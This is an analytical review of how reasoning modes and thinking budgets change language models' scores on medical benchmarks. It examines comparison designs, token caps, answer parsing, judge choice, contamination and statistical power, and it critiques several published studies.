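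The test may inflate the gain because this score counts only descriptions that contain an error. A model that flags more errors therefore has more chances to be right and loses no points for false alarms. In one example, Qwen3-32B with reasoning on "corrected" an accurate account of a muscle and skin disease by adding unnecessary laboratory findings. In a clinic, someone would have to review each false alarm.

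The other feature is that Iwase and colleagues filtered the Japanese items for difficulty using a group of models that included versions of Qwen3-32B. This filtering may have favoured one mode. The English set didn't go through that filter, so its smaller gain may be the safer estimate.

### What the failing tasks have in common

Reasoning helped least on tasks where the model has to reproduce information, such as giving the tumour code listed in a catalogue, writing a note that matches a conversation, or reporting what an image shows. The model can't infer these answers from general medical knowledge. It can answer directly if it has the information, and reasoning gives it more room to guess if it doesn't.

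MEDRECT's breakdown by error type supports the same conclusion. On the Japanese set, reasoning raised the rate at which Qwen3-32B identified the sentence containing the error from 43.3% to 93.3% for drug-choice errors and from 47.5% to 82.5% for errors in procedures and other interventions. For errors in physical findings, the rate rose only from 45.8% to 58.3%. A model can detect a wrong treatment by working through the case, because the treatment conflicts with the other details, while an altered finding leaves fewer clues. The first two categories each contain 40 or fewer descriptions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the differences are large.

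This pattern reflects the kind of task more than whether the questions come from an exam. MEDRECT's descriptions come from licensing exams, but the model has no options to choose from, and the gain from reasoning is among the largest in the evidence on any task. Reasoning also raised most scores on HealthBench's open-ended conversations, which aren't exams, while Mistral's smaller Ministral models did worse with it on exam questions.

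The Qwen3 results on the 87 clinical text tasks are harder to reconcile with this case. All eight sizes of the model improved with reasoning, even though many of the tasks consist of extracting or classifying what a record contains, which reasoning shouldn't improve. Perhaps the gains came mostly from the tasks that involve diagnosis. Reasoning may also help a model follow complicated instructions about what to extract and how to format it, which matters in a record with dozens of entries but not when the whole answer is one code. Scores for each type of task with the mode on and off would distinguish between these explanations.

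## Why published gains differ so widely

Two papers from November 2026 report very different gains from reasoning. Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMedEval*, report that reasoning models beat general-purpose models by 20 to 40 percentage points on medical exam questions. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compared six models with reasoning on and off, and found a gain of 0.48 points for Claude Opus 5 on MedQA. Most of the difference comes from what each group compared, and some from how they ran and scored the models.

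### OpenMedEval's 20 to 40 points

Bi and colleagues tested 172 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, on 326,100 multiple-choice questions in 93 sets. All but 453 of the questions are in Chinese, and most come from qualifying and senior promotion exams for Chinese doctors. Every model was given the same five worked examples, always picked its most probable token, and could reply with at most 2,048 tokens. A model's overall score is the unweighted average of its scores on the 93 sets.

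Reasoning models took the top ten places. The DeepSeek-R1 family averaged 68.9%, compared with 42.1% for Qwen2.5, 41.0% for Qwen3 and 35.1% for Llama. Chance can't explain gaps of 27 to 34 points, since the sampling error with this many questions is below a tenth of a point. But a large sample doesn't show what caused the gaps, and these families differ in much more than reasoning.

The models differ in age and size. The Llama family in the study goes back to Llama 2, from 2023, while R1 came out in 2025, and each family average mixes models of very different sizes.

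Training data may matter most. On the US licensing questions, the full-size R1 scored 97.0% and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 95.0%, a gap of 2 points. On the Chinese exams, R1 scored 75.5% and Llama scored 52.0%, a gap of 23.5 points. Meta trained Llama mainly on English text, so much of the Chinese gap probably reflects how well each model handles Chinese medical material.

Bi and colleagues write that every model answered every question, but the published English scores don't fit that. The English questions appear to consist of 79 on kidney disease and 374 from the US exam. QwQ-32B's 82.09% on the US exam matches 307 right answers out of 374, but no whole number of right answers out of 374 gives R1's 97.0%. That score does match 194 out of 200, so some models may have been tested on fewer questions.

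The general-purpose models aren't a clean control group either, because they include Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, which can both reason before they answer. gpt-oss-120b had the highest score of all on the US exam, 97.5%.

The prompt may also have lowered the ordinary models' scores. Each of the five worked examples gave the letter of the answer first and a short explanation after it. A model that copies this pattern answers before it writes any reasoning, so the explanation can't improve the answer. The instructions contradicted the examples by telling models to reason and then give a letter. Many models seem to have written very little. Those with 7 to 14 billion parameters finished the questions 1,000 to 1,800 times as fast as the 70-billion-parameter R1, and size alone can't account for that.

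Qwen3-235B, from a Chinese company, scored 55.1% on the Chinese exams, while the 8-billion-parameter version of R1 scored 69.8%. Yet the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B came seventh out of 71 entries in the Medmarks ranking by Warner and colleagues. The prompts or the scoring may have lowered Qwen3's score on the Chinese exams, which is a reason to doubt the whole ranking based on them.

Bi and colleagues found that, under these conditions, the open-weight models that did best on Chinese medical exams were ones trained to reason. This does not establish their broader conclusion that training for reasoning is essential for medical AI. The 20 to 40 points also do not estimate what a user gains by turning reasoning on.

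### Same-model, sibling and cross-model comparisons

The best evidence on reasoning modes comes from testing the same model with reasoning on and off. Comparing the reasoning and instruct versions of one base model gives weaker evidence because their later training differs. Comparing different models, as OpenMedEval does, gives the weakest evidence, since the models may have nothing in common.

One study allows all three on the same questions. Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?*, tested 77 models, partly on MedAgentsBench. This benchmark has 862 hard questions, each answered correctly by fewer than half of the systems in an earlier test. The table averages the models' scores over the benchmark's nine subsets. Cogito, from the company Deep Cogito, is a hybrid model like Qwen3.

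| Comparison | Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | Cogito v1 Preview 70B, off and on | 19.6 | 22.3 | 2.7 |
| Same model | Qwen3-32B, off and on | 17.1 | 21.6 | 4.5 |
| Sibling | Llama-3.3-70B, R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 14.8 | 21.3 | 6.5 |
| Sibling | Phi-4, Phi-4-reasoning | 16.7 | 23.6 | 6.9 |
| Sibling | DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 20.4 | 31.5 | 11.1 |
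| Cross-model | GPT-4o, o3 | 23.8 | 47.3 | 23.5 |

The gain is larger when the two models in a pair have less in common. In the last row, o3 beats GPT-4o by more than 20 points, but o3 is also newer and was trained differently throughout, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Six pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The same-model gains may also understate the effect of reasoning, because the hybrid models scored close to random guessing (20.6%) in both modes, which left little room for a difference to show.

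### Different weights and neglected direct modes

A sibling comparison can overstate or understate the benefit of reasoning. Mistral's smaller Ministral models did worse in their reasoning versions, perhaps because of the training. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) gave the same kind of medical training to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and to a version of it that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning text. The version without R1's reasoning consistently scored higher on the medical tests. This may show only that the R1-trained version responded badly to medical training, rather than that learning to reason does harm.

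The starting model also affects the size of the gain. Ren and colleagues tested two versions of HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical reasoning model, on choosing drugs and procedures from hospital records. The version built on Llama-3.1-8B improved from 28.5% to 37.3%, but the version built on the stronger Qwen2.5-7B improved only from 40.4% to 41.0%. They report these as relative gains of 31.11% and 1.49%. Relative gains look larger when the starting score is low, and a reader who mistakes 31% for percentage points would overestimate the actual gain of 8.8 points by more than three times.

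Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off can also mislead, usually by exaggerating the gain, because the developer may have put little work into the model's direct answers. This may have happened with GLM-5.2. The problem is worse for a model trained only to reason before answering. Researchers can make it answer directly by inserting an empty reasoning section, but it was not trained to answer that way.

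The *KMed-31B Technical Report* contains a rough test of how much this matters. The researchers gave Gemma-4-31B-IT further medical training, separately for direct answering and for reasoning. The four exam tests in the table are the same ones used earlier for the six models.

| Test | Gain from reasoning, original Gemma | Gain from reasoning, after medical training |
|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA Text | 4.76 | 2.32 |
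| NEJM AI QA | 3.95 | 1.72 |
| JAMA Clinical Challenge | 2.13 | 1.80 |
| MedQA | 1.33 | 0.00 |
| Average | 3.04 | 1.46 |

The average gain from reasoning fell by half after the training. On MedXpertQA, the training raised the score for direct answers from 53.86% to 56.32% but left the score with reasoning almost unchanged. Better training of the direct mode can therefore provide part of what a reasoning mode adds on exam questions. On the health conversations in HealthBench Hard, however, the gain from reasoning grew from 0.85 to 9.61 points. The two training programs weren't identical, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

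Studies that cut a model's reasoning short and force an answer also overstate the benefit of longer reasoning, because a model stopped partway through does worse than one that planned a short argument.

### Answers that run out of room

By contrast, a cap on the length of the whole reply makes reasoning look worse. If a model reaches the cap before it answers, the grading program normally marks the question wrong. If a cap cuts off 10% of a model's replies and the model would have answered half of those questions correctly, its score drops by 5 percentage points, about the average gain from reasoning on MedQA across the six models.

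On *ATLAS* (2025), a set of difficult science questions, the token limit cut off 10.38% of Grok 4's replies and 8.22% of those from ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking. Warner and colleagues allowed about 32,000 tokens, but MiroThinker 1.5 30B still reached the limit in 13% of its replies. Only six other models did so in 1% or more of theirs.

OpenMedEval's cap of 2,048 tokens is about a sixteenth as long. Bi and colleagues used the same cap for every model to be fair, and they acknowledge that it disadvantages models that reason at length. They didn't count how many replies it cut off, but they report that 99.2% of replies from the R1 family were in the required format. If a cut-off reply counted as a format failure, any loss from the cap averaged less than one point across the family.

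### Answers that the program can't read

Most multiple-choice tests use a program to find the chosen option in the model's reply, often by searching for a fixed pattern such as "The answer is B". If the model words its answer differently, a correct answer can be marked wrong. How often the search fails depends on the model and the questions. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern search failed to find an answer in 0.3% of the replies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on an easy science test, but in 25.2% of its replies on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For Gemma-3-27B, the rates were 0.0% and 3.6%.

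Errors like these can reverse a ranking. According to *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), Gemma-3-27B scored higher than Qwen3-32B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when graded by pattern matching, but lower when graded by humans.

Scores on medical tests also depend on how answers are graded. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) scored models' lists of answers to MedQA questions by strict matching and then with a language model that recognized equivalent wording. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 25.79% by strict matching and 74.37% by the lenient method. GPT-4.1 mini scored 18.98% and 73.15%. The lenient method narrowed the gap between the two models from 6.8 points to 1.2.

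Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to work step by step cut even its lenient score by about two thirds, to 27.90%. The drop is more likely to have happened because many of its longer replies didn't end in a usable list than because the model lost medical knowledge.

Format errors can shrink or inflate the measured gain from reasoning, depending on whether the grading program misreads more of the reasoned replies or the direct ones. In OpenMedEval, the reasoning models in the R1 family followed the required format 99.2% of the time, against 94.7% for the newer Llama models and 91.8% for Gemma. When a reply broke the format and had no clear final answer, the program took the first option letter it found, which could be an option the model had considered and then rejected. Format errors can't explain much of the headline gap, though. Llama would have gained only 5.3 points even if every badly formatted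 reply had been a right answer marked wrong.

Warner and colleagues noticed in early trials that models were losing points for correct answers. GPT-5.1, for example, sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for something concise. The team reduced the problem by accepting the letter, the full text of the option, or both.

### Judges and long replies

When a language model grades free-text replies, the choice of judge can affect the score more than the reasoning mode does. Ren and colleagues had two judges grade the same Qwen2.5-7B replies to 500 HealthBench conversations. GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 0.247 and GPT-4.1 mini gave 0.420. This 17-point difference is almost twice the largest gain that any of the six models got from reasoning on a HealthBench set. A score with reasoning from one paper is therefore comparable to a score without reasoning from another only if the same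 model judged both.

Longer replies have an advantage even when the same judge scores both modes, which can make the gain from reasoning look too large. Few published comparisons adjust their scores for length.

### Questions the model has already seen

Test questions that appear in a model's training data can bias every comparison, in a direction that depends on the design. When the same model is tested with and without reasoning, the gain looks too small because the model can reproduce memorized answers without reasoning. The gain looks too large in comparisons between different models, since the reasoning models are usually newer and more likely to have been trained on the questions. A reasoning variant trained on MedQA's own training questions also has an advantage on that style of question, even if the test questions were not in its training data.

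Bi and colleagues took their Chinese questions from published practice materials and old exam archives, so copies could easily be in the training data. To look for signs of memorization, they compared scores on older and newer licensing exams. The 168 models with complete results averaged 39.57% on the exams from 2017 to 2020 and 46.92% on those from 2021 to 2024. Memorization should raise scores more on the older questions, which have circulated for longer, so this result is mildly reassuring. But the later exams may have been easier, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out contamination.

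Merenda and colleagues used a more direct check called MELD, which gives a model the beginning of a test question and measures how closely the model's continuation matches the original. A near-exact match is strong evidence that the model has seen the question, but a poor match proves little because nobody knows how many memorized questions the check misses.

### The choice of questions

Gains in points look too small on tests such as MedQA, where scores are already near the maximum. Very difficult tests can also hide a gain, as shown by the hybrid models' scores, which are close to chance.

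The mix of questions also changes the result. In Bazoge's French exam questions, reasoning added 10.67 points on multi-step questions and 4.02 on recall questions. If a test has a share *s* of multi-step questions, the expected average gain is

$$10.67\,s + 4.02\,(1 - s).$$

The gain would be 6.2 points with the 32.8% that Thapa and colleagues found across 11 biomedical tests, and 9.1 points with MedXpertQA's 76%. The models are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes only from the questions.

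The choice of test can even determine whether a paper finds that reasoning helps or hurts. In the study by Merenda and colleagues, turning reasoning on lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 52.7% to 45.0% on MedARC-QA, a set of 100 questions designed to catch models that rely on familiar patterns. Reasoning raised the same model's score from 12.0% to 25.0% on MetaMedQA, which tests whether a model recognizes the limits of its knowledge.

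### Four more right answers out of 260

Small differences also arise by chance. *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering* (Antaki, Mikhail and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 260 paywalled ophthalmology questions. The model got 247 right (95.0%) at low reasoning effort and 251 right (96.5%) at high effort, and this gain of 1.5 points may be due to chance.

Both settings answered the same questions, so the comparison should be paired. Only the questions that exactly one setting got right help to tell them apart. Let *b* be the number that only the high setting got right and *c* the number that only the low setting got right. We can calculate from the totals that *b* − *c* = 4, but we can't determine *b* or *c* individually.

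McNemar's test asks how often luck alone would produce a split at least this uneven. If the two settings were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, equally likely to favor either one. The exact two-sided probability is

$$p = 2 \sum_{k=b}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}.$$

The low setting got 13 questions wrong and the high setting got 9 wrong, so *b* can't exceed 13 and *c* can't exceed 9. That limits the possibilities:

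| Only high effort right (*b*) | Only low effort right (*c*) | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.39 |
| 13 | 9 | 0.52 |

By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when *p* is below 0.05. Even the most favorable case, in which high effort corrected four answers and spoiled none, misses that threshold, because it is only as surprising as a coin landing on the same side four times in a row. High effort would have needed at least six corrections and no new mistakes (*p* = 0.03). Comparing many settings at once calls for a stricter threshold, because one of them is likely to look good by luck. The test is too small to show whether high effort helps.

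How many questions would it take to detect a gain of two points? Let *d* be the share of questions on which the settings disagree and δ the true gain, here 0.02. To have an 80% chance of reaching *p* < 0.05, the test needs about

$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

questions.

| Share of questions on which the settings disagree | Questions needed |
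|---|---|
| 4% | About 800 |
| 6% | About 1,200 |
| 10% | About 2,000 |
| 20% | About 3,900 |

The number of questions needed depends heavily on *d*, the share of questions on which a model's two settings disagree, because every disagreement adds noise. Two settings of a strong model may disagree on only 4% or 5% of the questions in an easy test, while those of a weaker model may disagree much more often on a difficult one. MedQA's 1,273 questions are just about enough in the first case but not in the second. A specialty test with 100 to 300 questions can detect only large gains.

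Reordering the answer options adds more variation. Warner and colleagues found that Grok 4's score on the 100-question M-ARC varied by 11 points when they shuffled the options and by only 2 when they repeated the test in the same order. A paper that ran each mode once, with one option order, can't show how much of its gain would remain in a second run.

### A checklist for reading a comparison

1. **Which models?** Trust the size of a gain most when one model ran with reasoning on and off. For siblings, look for the same result in several families. For unrelated models, don't attribute the gain to reasoning.
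2. **What did the model do without reasoning?** Find out whether it gave a bare letter, wrote out steps in its reply, or had an off switch that its developer trained it to use.
3. **How long could the replies be?** Look for the cap and the share of replies that reached it. If the paper gives only the cap, the score with reasoning may be too low.
4. **How did the researchers score the answers?** Check the share of unreadable replies in each mode. For free text, check that one judge graded both modes and that the scores account for length.
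5. **What was the starting score?** A gain of one point from 95% and a gain of ten from 40% could come from equally useful reasoning. Convert relative gains into points.
6. **Could the models have seen the questions?** Prefer paywalled questions or ones written after the models' training ended.
7. **How many answers changed in each direction?** If the paper doesn't report this, multiply the gain by the number of questions. A net change of fewer than six answers is never significant on a paired test, and a larger one may not be either.

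## How accuracy changes as a model thinks longer

Most comparisons treat reasoning as either on or off, but its length can vary from a few dozen tokens to more than ten thousand. A tight thinking budget would save most of the tokens, but it would keep the accuracy gain only if most of that gain comes early. *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how accuracy on medical questions changes with the length of reasoning. This study is separate from OpenMedEval, although their lead authors share a surname.

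### Seven budgets on fifteen question sets

The group tested six sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, and five versions of DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5 to 70 billion. Each of the 15 question sets had 200 multiple-choice questions. Fourteen sets covered seven specialties at two levels, one for attending physicians and a harder one for chief physicians. The last set drew on a kidney journal. The group set budgets of 0, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 reasoning tokens and included a run with no limit.

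Qwen3 has a built-in budget setting. DeepSeek-R1 doesn't, so the researchers cut its reasoning short themselves:

1. The model reasons about the question with no limit.
2. A program keeps the first 64 tokens of that text (or 128, and so on) and deletes the rest.
3. The model answers from what is left.

The researchers take the similar results for the two families as a sign that their truncation method works. This is weak support, because Qwen3's budget also stops the model partway through an argument, which probably makes the scores at small budgets too low. The researchers acknowledge this problem for DeepSeek-R1.

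Accuracy rose quickly up to 256 tokens and slowly beyond 512. Overall, reasoning added 15 to 20 points for the smaller models and 5 to 10 for the larger ones. The group divided the curve into three ranges:

| Reasoning tokens | The researchers' label | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 256 | High efficiency | Real-time applications |
| 256 to 512 | Balanced | Routine clinical support |
| Above 512 | High accuracy | Critical diagnoses only |

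### Checking the formula

The researchers also fitted a formula to their results. If *T* is the thinking budget in tokens and *M* is the model's size in billions of parameters, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \alpha \ln(T+1) + \beta \ln(M) + \gamma,$$

with α ≈ 0.08, β ≈ 0.12 and a constant γ that depends on how difficult the question set is. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1, so 0.08 means 8 percentage points.

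In a logarithmic formula, every doubling of the budget adds about the same amount, here 0.08 × ln 2, or 5.5 points. The first 256 tokens should therefore add a great deal:

$$0.08 \times \ln(257) \approx 0.44.$$

That is 44 points, more than twice the largest gain the researchers report. The size term has the same problem.

| Change | Formula with natural logarithms | Formula with base-10 logarithms | Reported |
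|---|---|---|---|
| Budget from 0 to 256 tokens | +44 points | +19 points | +5 to 20 points from reasoning |
| Size from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters | +59 points | +26 points | +17.5 points on the chief-level heart questions |

The table includes a base-10 column because the main text writes "log" without a base. However, the caption of the researchers' graph uses "ln", and the slope they derive from the formula, α/(*T* + 1), is correct only for natural logarithms. With base 10, the budget term would be close to the gains of the smaller models but still about twice those of the larger ones.

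The formula implies an implausibly low score for Qwen3-235B without reasoning. With no limit on its reasoning, the model usually wrote 1,000 to 2,000 reasoning tokens and scored 59.5% on the chief-level neurology questions. The formula attributes 55 to 61 of those points to reasoning, so the model would score between −1% and 4% if it answered directly. Random guessing would score about 17% if the questions have six options, as the paper's sample questions do.

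The reported precision is also doubtful. The researchers put the formula's typical error at 2 points, but a score near 60% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points from chance alone, so a formula can't be expected to predict scores on single sets that closely.

The constants are therefore wrong, or the published formula isn't the one the researchers fitted. The general shape may still be right. If reasoning adds 5 to 20 points by 256 tokens, α has to be between about 0.009 and 0.036, so each doubling of the budget adds 0.6 to 2.5 points. Gains of that size are worth having, but a single set of 200 questions can't measure them reliably.

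The boundaries at 256 and 512 tokens have little support. A logarithmic curve flattens gradually, with no point where one range ends and another begins. The researchers set the boundaries where the slope falls below 0.0003 and 0.0001 per token, but with their own α the slope doesn't reach 0.0001 until about 800 tokens. If α is closer to 0.02, the slope reaches 0.0001 at about 200 tokens.

### What happens on a single question

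The paper's appendix shows how each model answered three cases at each budget. In the first, a woman's nerve damage began six months before doctors diagnosed her diabetes, so diabetes is probably not the cause. In the second, the models must identify which structure is damaged in a man whose eyes are fixed on the tip of his nose after a brain haemorrhage. In the third, they must give a stroke-risk score. The table counts how many of the six Qwen3 models chose only the correct option.

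| Case | 0 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve damage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Brain haemorrhage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Stroke-risk score | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

On any one question, the models fail until their reasoning reaches the decisive step, and then they mostly succeed. The smooth curve for a whole test averages many such jumps, which happen at different reasoning lengths. Budgets of 64 or 128 tokens were nearly useless for these cases, although the researchers recommend them for routine screening.

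Cutting off a model's reasoning partway can also produce a worse answer than no reasoning at all. In the nerve-damage case, Qwen3-235B chose the right answer with 0, 64 and 128 tokens. It named four options at 256 tokens and three at 512, then returned to the right answer at 1,024. The longer reasoning had raised other possibilities, and the model reached its token limit before it could reject them.

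Three cases chosen as illustrations can't represent 3,000 questions, and the answer key for the third is debatable. Under the original ABCD score, which leaves out diabetes, the answer would be 3 points instead of 4, and several models answered 3 at small budgets. Many answers at small budgets also listed several options when only one was required, so some of the measured gain may come from models working out what kind of answer to give.

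### Curves from other tests

Outside medicine, accuracy can start rising later and keep rising for much longer. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) strictly limited how many tokens Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, could use for reasoning. It found no significant gain from the first 256 tokens, because the model used them to restate the task. Beyond 512 tokens, accuracy rose steadily up to the largest limit, 4,096. Testing the model only at the lengths that look most efficient for medical questions would have missed this gain.

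*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested larger budgets, up to 16,000 tokens, on 60 competition mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1-32B scored 28.2% at 500 tokens, and its accuracy rose more and more slowly up to 12,000 tokens, then fell. Each problem is worth 1.7 points, so a small fall may reflect only one or two problems. The long rise is harder to attribute to chance, and it suggests that a 512-token limit that suits one kind of task may not suit another.

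For medicine, the effort levels of OpenAI's gpt-oss models provide a better test than truncation because the models were trained to use them, so a model told to use low effort can plan a short argument from the start. Warner and colleagues ran both model sizes at all three effort levels on the 19 checkable Medmarks tests. The table shows the win rates. It also shows the hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip, a rough measure of how much text each setting produced.

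| Model | Measure | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120b | Win rate | 0.552 | 0.577 | 0.587 |
| | H100 hours | 2.6 | 5.5 | 39.0 |
| gpt-oss 20b | Win rate | 0.482 | 0.520 | 0.536 |
| | H100 hours | 1.1 | 2.8 | 22.2 |

Both models improved at each step. For the larger model, going from low to medium effort doubled the computing time and raised the win rate by 0.025, while going from medium to high multiplied the time by seven and raised the win rate by only 0.009. If gains were logarithmic in computing time, the second step should have added more than twice as much as the first. The smaller model shows the same pattern. Win rates and computing time are both rough measures, so these results don't disprove a logarithmic law, but they suggest that returns on medical tests shrink even faster than that.

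Accuracy rose with reasoning effort on every test except PubMedQA and one that measures whether a model recognizes that none of the listed answers is right.

Models also seem to use more reasoning tokens than they need. *Optimizing Inference-Time Compute for Medical Reasoning via Uncertainty Quantification* describes a training method that rewards short reasoning when the model is confident and longer reasoning when it isn't. The method cut reasoning tokens by a factor of 4.7 to 6.4 on six medical tests, with little loss of accuracy.

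### A higher cap doesn't make every model think longer

A budget is only an upper limit, and a model may stop well short of it. *Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 25 text models on five medical tests while raising the cap on reply length. If a model reached the cap without answering, a program added the opening of an answer and made the model complete it.

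Models without a reasoning mode wrote about 500 to 1,000 tokens however high the cap was, and their accuracy soon stopped rising. They never produced longer reasoning, so these results don't show whether it would help them.

Raising the length cap brought most reasoning models little or no gain in accuracy on PubMedQA, where the prompt includes the study's results. On MedXpertQA and MedCalc-Bench, many of them wrote more and scored higher with a higher cap. The gpt-oss models gave short responses on PubMedQA and MedQA even under a high cap, but used much of the allowed length on the difficult tests.

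Training explains some of the differences. HuatuoGPT-o1 was trained on reasoning text from GPT-4o, reasons briefly, and gained little from a higher cap. Another medical model, m1, was trained on the longer reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and used far more of its budget. Its 32-billion-parameter version overtook larger models on MedXpertQA as the cap rose. Models with medical training generally did worse than general-purpose ones on MedCalc-Bench, which depends more on arithmetic and applying formulas correctly than on clinical knowledge.

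Models that read images gained much less from a higher cap, and on simple image questions most gained nothing. One of them, QVQ-72B, sometimes replied that it couldn't see the picture.

### One long chain or several short ones

A model can use extra tokens to extend one argument or to make several separate attempts. Oh and colleagues compared these approaches on two small medical models, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B and m1-7B. In the sequential version, the model wrote up to 512 tokens, then a program added the word "wait" to make the model continue and revise. In the parallel version, the model answered the question several times independently, and a vote among those answers decided the final one.

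The vote took length into account. If *n*<sub>a</sub> replies chose answer *a* and their average length was *L*<sub>a</sub> tokens, the score of that answer was

$$s_a = \frac{n_a}{\log L_a}.$$

Suppose five replies averaging 2,000 tokens give the answer B and four averaging 300 tokens give the answer C. Dividing each answer's votes by the natural logarithm of its average reply length gives B a score of 5/7.6 = 0.66 and C a score of 4/5.7 = 0.70, so C wins with fewer votes. The researchers adopted this rule because some reasoning models do worse when their solutions are long.

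| Test | Best use of tokens, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | Best use of tokens, m1-7B |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | Parallel | Parallel |
| MedQA and MedBullets | Parallel, with little gain from longer chains | An even mix, or one longer chain |
| MedXpertQA | No clear difference | Sequential |
| MedCalc-Bench | One longer chain | One longer chain |

On PubMedQA, both models became less accurate with each round of revision. For m1, accuracy fell while coverage, the share of questions on which the right answer appeared at any point, rose, so the model was reaching right answers and then replacing them with wrong ones.

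Voting may suit the easier tests because it amplifies whatever the model already tends to answer. With two plausible answers and nine independent replies, the majority is right 73% of the time if each reply has a 60% chance of being right, but only 27% of the time if each has a 40% chance. Replies from one model share many mistakes, so the actual effect is smaller in both directions.

*Test-Time Scaling in Clinical Decision Making* reports that voting across several attempts scored up to 30 points higher than a single attempt on medical questions and images. That is the largest gain among several combinations of task and prompt, and a typical gain is probably much smaller.

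Parallel attempts can run at the same time, so the user waits barely longer than for one, while a sequential chain must finish each step before starting the next. Running attempts in parallel doesn't reduce the number of tokens generated, however. The comparison also used two models with 7 billion parameters each, and a stronger model, which abandons right answers less often, might do better with long chains.

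### A wrong hint from an "expert physician"

Users often include their own opinion when they ask a question. Oh and colleagues tested whether more reasoning keeps a wrong opinion from misleading a model. For each question, they had GPT-4o pick the most plausible wrong option, then added a comment supporting that option to the prompt. They presented the comment as coming from a "novice" or "expert" physician and made its tone tentative or confident.

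The hints lowered the accuracy of both models, and the physician's supposed expertise mattered most. The researchers then let the models think longer. A thinking budget 16 times as large worked best for m1. HuatuoGPT-o1 hardly used the larger budget and sometimes did worse with it, but a mix of sequential and parallel attempts helped it in most conditions. Both models recovered to about their no-hint accuracy on MedQA, though a substantial gap remained on MedXpertQA.

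The expert in this test was always wrong, so the best strategy was to ignore the comment. In a real clinic, an experienced colleague is usually worth listening to. The results therefore show how much a bad hint reduces accuracy, but not whether the models give expert opinion too much weight overall.

Larger models may also be harder to mislead with a wrong answer. When Thapa and colleagues began models' replies with a wrong answer, an 8-billion-parameter medical model lost half its accuracy, while OpenAI's o4-mini lost almost none. The two experiments differ in where the wrong answer appeared, but both suggest that small models are more vulnerable. A clinic that uses a small model should probably leave the doctor's guess out of the prompt, especially for difficult cases.

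### Why wrong answers tend to be longer

Warner and colleagues compared the length of right and wrong answers from reasoning models of all sizes. The models typically wrote more when they were wrong. The pattern was extreme for GLM-4.5 Air and MiroThinker 1.5 30B, where very long replies made up a large share of the wrong answers. The gpt-oss models did the same at each effort level.

One could conclude that models talk themselves into mistakes, but the same pattern would appear even if every extra token helped. Take a made-up test with 100 easy and 100 hard questions:

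| | Average reasoning | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 400 tokens | 95 | 5 |
| Hard questions | 2,000 tokens | 40 | 60 |

The right answers average about 870 tokens and the wrong ones about 1,880 because harder questions lead to both longer reasoning and more errors. If a cap of 400 tokens would reduce the right answers on the hard questions from 40 to 30, longer reasoning is useful even though wrong answers are longer on average.

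To test whether longer thinking itself lowers accuracy, researchers have to vary its length on the same questions. Raising the effort level does this, and it improved the gpt-oss models on nearly every medical test. Warner's group therefore rejects the idea that more thinking generally produces more wrong answers.

Still, longer reasoning does cause errors in some conditions. In the "wait" experiment on PubMedQA, m1 gave up right answers as it revised them. In Zhao and colleagues' test of short factual questions, gpt-oss-20b guessed more and declined less at high effort. Most medical exams don't let a model decline, so their results can't show a clinic whether longer reasoning makes a model more likely to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

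Unusually long reasoning is a sign that the question was hard for the model and that its answer is more likely to be wrong, so a person has good reason to check it.

### Whether small models gain most

Bi, Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps small models most, with gains of 15 to 20 points, compared with 5 to 10 for large ones. But their formula gives small models an α of 0.095 instead of 0.08, which would make their gains only about a fifth larger, not two to four times as large.

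Smaller models also gained more from reasoning in other comparisons within a single model family. In the study of 87 clinical text tasks, turning on Qwen3's reasoning mode added 5 to 6 points for the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters and about 2 points for the versions with 32 and 235 billion. In Medmarks, going from low to high effort raised the win rate of the smaller gpt-oss model by 0.054 and the larger one by 0.034.

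The rule does not hold when the models come from different developers. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* compares six models, and GLM-5.2 is by far the largest of the four whose size is public. Turning on reasoning raised its MedXpertQA score by 21 points. Gemma-4-31B-IT, which has less than a twentieth as many parameters, gained under 5 points.

A model's score when it answers directly, without reasoning, predicts its gain from reasoning much better than its size does. Ranking the six models from lowest to highest direct score on MedXpertQA gives the same order as ranking them from largest to smallest gain, except that Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-397B swap places. GLM-5.2 had the lowest direct score and the largest gain, and Claude Opus 5 had the highest direct score and the smallest gain. Within a family, the small models usually have the lowest direct scores, so size and starting score are easy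 to confuse. Across families, a very large model with a poorly trained direct mode has the most to gain.

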